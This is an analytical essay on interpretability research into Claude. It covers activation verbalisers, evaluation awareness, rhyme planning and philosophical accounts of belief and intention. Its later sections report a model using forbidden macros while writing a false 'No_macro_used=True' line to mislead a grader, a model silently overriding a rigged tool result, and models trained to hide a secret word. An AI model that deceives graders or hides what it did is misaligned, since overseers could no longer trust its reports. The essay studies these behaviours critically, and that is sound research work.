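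Adding the vector avoids this problem but shows only that the method can detect something the experimenters put there. Subtracting it is more informative, because the rate could fall only if there was already something to remove. In three evaluations where Claude sometimes mentioned a test openly, subtracting more of the vector made both the descriptions and the open remarks rarer. So whatever the vector represents seems to contribute to those remarks.

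Verbalisers can also find content that isn't in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one to the activation differences between models trained to conceal a secret word and their original versions, and recovered the word for most of the models. Subtracting the original model's activation removes much of what depends only on the text. Together, these results make it likely that Claude's activations often encode something like "this is a test", though the exact wording of the descriptions is less reliable.

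### Silence when nobody has asked

Anthropic's summary of the findings, that Claude suspects a test "more often than it lets on", suggests that Claude holds the suspicion back, but its silence may show only that nothing triggered a disposition to mention it. The task in SWE-bench is to fix faults in software, and a remark about benchmarks would contribute nothing. Similarly, someone doing a crossword on a train may notice rain and not mention it, because nobody has asked and the rain has nothing to do with the crossword.

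When asked about the largest planet, the model normally answers "Jupiter", the forbidden word, and the experimenter had measured how often, so the word's absence needed an explanation. There is no such baseline for how often a model says, during a programming task, that it suspects a test.

Researchers could stop 100 transcripts whose descriptions refer to a test and 100 whose descriptions don't, and ask Claude, "Is this a test?" If it says yes in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, it was already disposed to report the suspicion if asked. If it says yes in 90 of each group, the question probably created the suspicion. If it always says no, either something prevents it from saying yes, it can't put what it encodes into words, or the descriptions were wrong.

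Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer their method to asking Claude a follow-up question because the question lets Claude combine clues it hadn't combined before, and Claude's answer may be dishonest. These are good reasons not to treat the answer as a record of what Claude suspected earlier, but the answer can still show what Claude is disposed to say when asked.

Showing that something held the remark back would require a prompt that normally produces the remark and an obstacle whose removal restores it. For example, researchers could ask the model to comment on anything unusual about the situation. If an earlier version replied that it looked like a test and a later version didn't, the training in between would be a plausible cause. If deleting a component then made the later version say this in tests, but not in ordinary conversations, that component would be suppressing the remark. The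 opening of the remark might also rise and then fall across the layers, as "Jupiter" did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim to have found such an obstacle.

The blackmail test is an intermediate case. Claude sometimes mentions there, without being asked, that it might be in a test, so the scenario can prompt the remark. Its silence in other transcripts may then be due to chance, like the survival of Hájek's lucky glass.

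### A rhyme chosen in advance

When someone asks for a couplet, the stimulus is clearly present, but we still need to know when the model settles on its response. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku contin_ues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, where a model writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, from planning, where it picks the rhyme first and writes towards it.

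The Anthropic researchers found signs of planning. At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write a comparison such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

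In 25 other poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed some plans.

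Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Opus 4.6 with an autoencoder. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit many times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ = R(edited) − R(original), gave them a direction in which to push the real activation:

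h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|.

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of pushing it, worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku but had no effect in Opus 4.6.

This shows that the content at the line break helps determine the ending. But "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the push overrode the rhyme instead of giving the model a new way to rhyme. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made that word more likely wherever it could occur.

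Another of their experiments avoids the second problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a system prompt offers a reward for even ones. Opus almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The experimenters edited the descriptions, changing only "reward" to "penalty", then pushed the activation in the corresponding direction and got many more odd numbers. It is hard to see how this edit could have worked by promoting particular numbers, so it probably changed something the model uses to choose between them. But the behaviour is fragile. It varies with the size of the reward, and the experimenters couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

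### Finding a rhyme and using it

Results for Claude don't necessarily hold for other models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens before the model would write it. The larger models in all three families encoded information about the rhyme there. But in ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

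Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took on the new rhyme. It did so up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models continued to depend on the last word of the first line. If that word was "fright", they could attend to it when producing a rhyme such as "night".

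In Gemma, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads carried most of the information, and patching the path through them had about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Any word with the new rhyme counted as a success, so even Gemma may have stored a sound at the line break rather than a particular word.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition of planning, under which a model plans a word only if its representation of that word causes both the word itself and the earlier words that prepare for it. In a simple case, a representation of "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a", and removing the representation changes the article. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

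In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), experimenters pushed the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, which changed both the final word and the words before it. But when they gave a model those changed words without pushing it, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they used only poems in which the model had already rhymed successfully. Still, the changed words didn't lead naturally to the new rhyme, which they would have done if the model had chosen them for that purpose.

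### What an intention adds

Someone who blushes when praised is disposed to blush but doesn't intend to. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention involves a kind of commitment. If Mia intends to catch the eight o'clock train, she stops asking herself whether to go, unless something new comes up. She works out what to do first, such as setting an alarm. If her bus to the station doesn't come, she looks for a taxi. An intention therefore tends to persist, guide the steps towards its goal, and make the person adjust when something blocks a step.

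The planned rhyme, "rabbit", meets the guidance criterion best. Its features influenced the earlier words of the line, and changing the features changed those words. By contrast, the "steward" that appeared in the middle layers after "actress" and "pilot" had no known effect.

The evidence for commitment is weaker. The planning features were active only at the line break, though the model can still access them through attention at later tokens, so the plan can remain available for the whole line. But Mia also keeps her intention when distracted. To test whether a model does the same, one could insert a phrase halfway through the line that slightly favors another rhyme and see whether the model still writes "rabbit".

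The switch to "habit" looks like an adjustment, because the new line still rhymes with "grab it". If the model has a goal here, it is probably to rhyme, and "rabbit" is only a means. But the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the line had begun, so the model may have chosen once from a shorter list of candidates without adjusting anything. A more revealing test would be to suppress "rabbit" only after the model had written "His hunger was like a starving". If the model was trying to rhyme, it might extend the line until it reached another rhyme, whereas otherwise it would more likely write "dog" and stop.

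An example from Bratman helps clarify the status of "habit" when the model writes "rabbit". A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. It is sensible for him to try for each target and see which he hits. But it would be irrational to intend to hit both, since he knows he can't, and he has no more reason to intend one than the other. Bratman concludes that he intends to hit neither, although he is trying to hit each.

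The line can end in only one word, and both candidates are active at the line break, which suggests that the model hasn't yet settled on either. The model represents "habit" as an option, and when "rabbit" wins, nothing in the evidence suggests that a mechanism suppressed "habit". A word can lose without being suppressed. If "rabbit" has a logit of 5 and "habit" has 4, softmax over the two words gives "habit" 27 per cent. If "rabbit" then rises to 8, "habit" falls to about 2 per cent, although its own logit hasn't changed. "Canberra" lost differently, because layer 20 lowered it by 14 points.

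One could still call "habit" a fallback, as a taxi is for Mia, but a fallback in Bratman's sense is part of a plan, and the model may have produced "habit" merely because it was the second-strongest candidate. If the features for "habit" became more active when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", something in the model would be compensating. If they stayed the same, "habit" would simply have been the strongest candidate left.

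### Do language models have beliefs and goals?

A suspicion is a kind of belief, so whether Claude suspects a test depends on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the main theories, including Robert Stalnaker's dispositional account. On that account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. By this standard, Claude suspects a test only if its behaviour in general, and not just a "yes" when asked, would make sense for something that had Claude's desires and believed it was in a test.

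Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold a similar view, that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain and predict its behaviour well enough. Eric Schwitzgebel's account is more demanding because it also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and it treats anything that lacks only these as a borderline case. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske require an internal state that represents the content and plays the right causal role. An autoencoder's description is most relevant to this last theory, but on its own it is evidence only about what the state represents, not about its causal role.

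Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on almost all of these theories, some language agents have beliefs and desires. Language agents are programs that add memory and planning to a language model. In one simulated town, an agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they wanted and used their suggestions. The program stored the agent's goals and plans as sentences, which people can read without a probe, and fed them back to the model each day. These stored plans are much closer to Bratman's idea of an intention than a rhyme that matters for one line.

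Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less confident about language models in general and leave open whether the models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. Programming agents are among their best candidates, because these agents divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts with no memory of the last, and several kinds of training and instruction influence the agents' behaviour in conflicting ways.

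The first of these points seems weak as an objection to intention, since Mia can intend to catch a train even if her employer told her which one to catch. The point is a better objection to desire. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's view that desires require a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, which most language agents lack.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard the models' sensitivity to wording as the most serious problem and consider two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. Under the second reply, inconsistent answers would be evidence of lying. But without independent evidence of what the model believes, someone could use that reply to defend almost any inconsistent model.

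Sceptics can reject this whole discussion on either of two views that Millière and Buckner describe: that ascribing beliefs to language models is a category error, or, more mildly, that it is a useful fiction. Millière and Buckner also report four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a belief-like state. It should track the truth, be consistent with related states, be readable by the same method in different domains, and affect what the model does. Claude's apparent suspicion meets the first condition fairly well, because it appears more often in tests than in ordinary use. The same autoencoder finds it in chemistry, programming and blackmail scenarios, which counts towards the third condition. Its consistency is untested, and the only evidence that it affects behaviour is Claude's own remarks about tests.

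### Predicting behaviour from a belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether ascribing a belief to a model helps to predict its behaviour. They used three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They took 500 cases of each kind and asked a model 16 questions about each case. The model had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet at certain odds.

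Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers and represents how strongly the model believes the statement in question. For a yes-or-no decision, they used

ln(odds of yes) = a + b ln(z / (1 − z)),

where a and b depend on the question. Suppose a is 0 and b is 2. A belief of 80 per cent has odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of a "yes" are 4², or 16 to 1, which is about 94 per cent. A belief of 20 per cent makes a "yes" only about 6 per cent likely.

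They then estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Weaker models did much worse and often gave different answers to equivalent questions. In the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the models believe anything. But the sceptic would then have to explain why assuming a belief predicts so much, including answers to kinds of question that were new to the method.

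The same approach could test Claude's suspicion. Researchers could stop a transcript and ask many copies of the model how likely this is to be a test, whether an email it sends will reach a real person, and whether it would bet on either. If one number predicted all the answers, and that number was higher where the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a test, then "suspects" would be a reasonable word for what the descriptions pick up. The copies would have to share the same transcript, because in the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, the reasoning that copies had in common typically explained about half of the variation in their stated probabilities. A suspicion may therefore be specific to one conversation rather than a property of the weights.

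Such a result would be stronger evidence that a model has beliefs than that it has intentions. Each question in the study calls for one decision, so the answers can't show whether a model persists with a plan or changes its approach when something goes wrong.

Cappelen and Dever instead infer beliefs from the fact that models answer questions. A study of Moore's paradox complicates this inference. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both parts could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it.

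*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models largely recognise the absurdity, and also recognise that it disappears when the speaker is only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, the worksheet setting raised their acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

But the models don't seem to reach these judgements by thinking about what a speaker believes. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what a speaker could say in various situations and, separately, which situations could lead a speaker to say each sentence. The two sets of answers didn't match. Models often accepted that a speaker might say the paradoxical sentence in situations that their earlier answers had ruled out. In their written reasoning, the models often recalled the paradox as a known rule, and the Qwen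 models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 per cent of cases.

This shows that a model can use the language of belief correctly by applying a rule about sentences. So if Claude said "I don't believe this is a test", its correct use of "believe" would be weak evidence that the sentence expressed a belief. This doesn't show that models lack beliefs, since a philosophy student may also recognise the paradox from a textbook.

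### Is anything hidden on purpose?

Claude could suspect a test without intending to conceal the suspicion. An intention to conceal it would have to guide what Claude writes. For example, Claude might begin a remark about the scenario and then rephrase it, or change the subject when a user came close to asking. If the user blocked one way of avoiding the question, Claude would find another. Failing to mention the suspicion in the middle of a programming task is not evidence of such an intention.

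A training run of Claude Mythos Preview is more suggestive. The model was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. That motive would explain why the model wrote a false statement. But the model may also have been echoing the instruction, and the verbaliser may have added the motive itself. One could test this by weakening the representation of the grader to see whether the line disappears, or by forbidding the line to see whether the model tries to mislead the grader in another way.

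The timing of decoded content can also count against an intention, since an intention can't guide an answer if it appears only once the answer is there. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of the model's features supports this by suggesting that Opus had already worked out the sum and that its own result outweighed the tool's.

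There is even less reason to call a suppressed token intended. When Qwen answers "Saturn" because the prompt forbids "Jupiter", the answer is a single word, so "Jupiter" has no earlier steps to guide. Nothing suggests that the model keeps looking for another way to say "Jupiter", either.

The model might instead intend the suppression. Someone who intended to keep the planet's name from a listener would also avoid calling it "the planet with the Great Red Spot". The models trained to conceal the word "gold" don't meet this standard, because they were much more likely to give it in another language, and a person who intended to keep the word secret would have seen that a translation gives it away.
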